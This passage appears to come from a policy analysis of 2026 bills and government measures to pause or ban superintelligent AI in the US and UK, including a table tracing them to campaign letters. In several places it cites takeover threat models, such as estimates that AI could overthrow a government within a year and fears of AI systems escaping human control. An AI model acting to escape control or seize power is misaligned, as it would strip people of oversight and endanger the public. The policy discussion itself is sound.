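Sanders would probably agree that the bill affects present AI, since he thinks the companies are already losing control of their products and should not make them more advanced. Legislators also ban some things before anyone has used them to do harm, and the sponsors give nuclear weapons as an example. But a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, whereas an engineer can hardly know whether some ability "could lead to" superintelligence. Twenty years is a long sentence for a wrong guess, although the recklessness standard would give some protection to an engineer who had tested a model carefully and found nothing.

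The precursor traits also conflict with the bill's plan for companies to apply for charters when the pause ends. If almost every frontier model can help automate AI research, the department could legally charter very few of them. A company might make its model legal by removing the forbidden abilities. That could work for hacking, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model's ability to speed up research comes largely from being good at programming and running experiments, skills many customers pay for.

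### "Pause to do what?"

Sanders had supported his case with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's vivid description of the OpenAI agents. Patel replied that he thought pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause meant to ensure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, well aligned and able to align their successors. He also thought a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain, and warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it. Developers could then presumably use all of it at once when the pause ended, and AI would advance faster than before.

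The bill gives the pause a purpose, setting up a regulator that can monitor advanced AI, which meets part of Patel's condition. But if the department hired everyone it needed and published excellent rules, the pause would end even with no progress in alignment research.

The data-centre bill would address Patel's worry about infrastructure, at least in the United States, because companies could not build up computing power while they waited. The sponsors' summary of the September bill mentions no such restriction.

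Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a fuller answer on Patel's podcast in November. He would pause progress on frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment were good enough to continue, and would work on those in the meantime. Christiano considers this urgent because he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

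Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how a company pausing alone could move its staff from making models more capable to alignment research and product work, then resume training if its pause did not lead others to stop. A compulsory national pause would also free these staff for that work, though the sponsors' summary includes no requirement that companies reassign them.

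This leaves a disagreement about timing. Patel would save the pause for when it would do the most good. Supporters of an early pause answer that stopping takes time, so nobody can do it at exactly the right moment, and that a first pause would make later ones easier. If Christiano's estimate for the coming year is even roughly right, waiting for a better moment is very risky. Someone who expects the danger later has more reason to wait until researchers know how they would use a pause.

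### The American bill's prospects

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren had backed a pause on advanced AI the week before, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders's best-known ally on the right, Steve Bannon, preferred executive action to legislation.

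Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill's ban includes prison sentences for people in their own industry, so endorsing it is a much stronger step than signing the pacing letter, which many of their colleagues did in July.

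Congress also has less drastic bills before it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced *S. 2938* (2025), which would require the energy secretary to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which came out on the same day as the Sanders and Casar bill, relies on voluntary guidelines.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would bar companies from letting recursive self-improvement continue unchecked until people had better control of it. He thought it might win some Republican votes.

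This would bring Casar closer to Amodei, who also wants Congress to restrict recursive self-improvement. But Amodei proposed only a waiting period, while Casar would make companies stop until the situation was under control. A narrow bill would also have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill does not define.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, which had spent almost two years briefing British legislators, drafted it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bill and the American plan to growing fears that powerful AI systems would escape human control.

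More than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the members of the two houses, signed a letter supporting action. The government refused to bring in a ban. MPs debated the subject on 26 October, and the bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November.

A backbench bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, and on the Fridays set aside for backbench bills, a single MP can usually block any bill that has not been debated by the end of the sitting. Sobel's bill was therefore more likely to prompt discussion than to become law.

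A British ban would still affect a leading developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But its parent company could move the work to California, so a ban in Britain alone would probably relocate the research more than prevent it. British ministers could do more by persuading the United States to join a ban, but the US government was showing little interest.

### What governments did instead

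President Trump resisted the calls for oversight in September even though company heads Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were among those making them. Parekh (2026) observed in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that neither Washington nor Beijing had taken up Amodei's proposal.

World leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly later that month. Technology executives were urging the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Trump announced in his speech that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (The News International, 2026). An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter noted that it did not change the legal definition of AI.

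The new name would not change what the Sanders and Casar bill covers, since the bill has its own definitions. But it could make a ban harder to explain, because in the administration's vocabulary a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on all AI, including the chatbots that many supporters of a ban use and like.

Also on 29 September, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them. Neither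 deadline requires a company to stop or slow any training.

Some state governments also preferred oversight to a ban. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to speed up work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. Fortune linked such proposals to the 2028 presidential race, in which both men are possible candidates.

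### How far these measures trace back to the calls

The table uses the same four grades as for the 2023 measures, from 1 (a direct citation) to 4 (a match in timing only).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Link to the calls | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Not passed | Its text cites the pause letter and the superintelligence statement | 1 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Not passed | Sanders cited the pacing letter when he announced it; its main demand matches the superintelligence statement | 1 for the pacing letter, 3 for the statement |
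| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Not passed | ControlAI drafted it | Stronger than 1 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | In force but voluntary | Outside auditors, as in the pause letter; signed 17 days after Amodei's essay | 3 |
| Trump's UN speech, September 2026 | No rule on AI development | It used the campaigners' word for a different purpose | None |

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill three weeks before FLI published the superintelligence statement, so the bill cannot be a result of the statement. Blumenthal had been holding hearings on AI since 2023.

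A politician who cites a letter finds it useful but may not have been persuaded by it. Senator Sanders was already worried about jobs and the power of technology billionaires, and he moved from data centres to a ban only after the OpenAI incident. He might have done so without any letter, but the letters let him quote computer scientists when he admits he is "not a computer scientist" himself. Campaigners' influence on Sobel's bill is clearer because they wrote it, although they needed an MP who already agreed with them.

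The accord is the only measure in the table that companies have begun to carry out, but its link to the calls for a ban is much weaker. Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 also included outside testing, so Trump's officials could have taken the idea from them. Amodei's essay may have sped up the accord, but the OpenAI incident had already given the White House a separate reason to want better controls.

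### The nearest thing to a compulsory halt

According to Parekh's newsletter, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. His brief account does not explain what legal power the government used. If it is right, officials have shown that they can stop a leading company from selling a frontier model, only weeks after Trump postponed even voluntary testing.

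A halt to sales would not have stopped Anthropic from using the models itself or training new ones, which is the kind of work that worried most signatories of the calls. The EU's AI Act is binding and applies during training, but it sets conditions for developing large models and does not forbid it. The companies' own delays in autumn 2026 held up training more directly than any law has, but the companies can end the delays whenever they choose.
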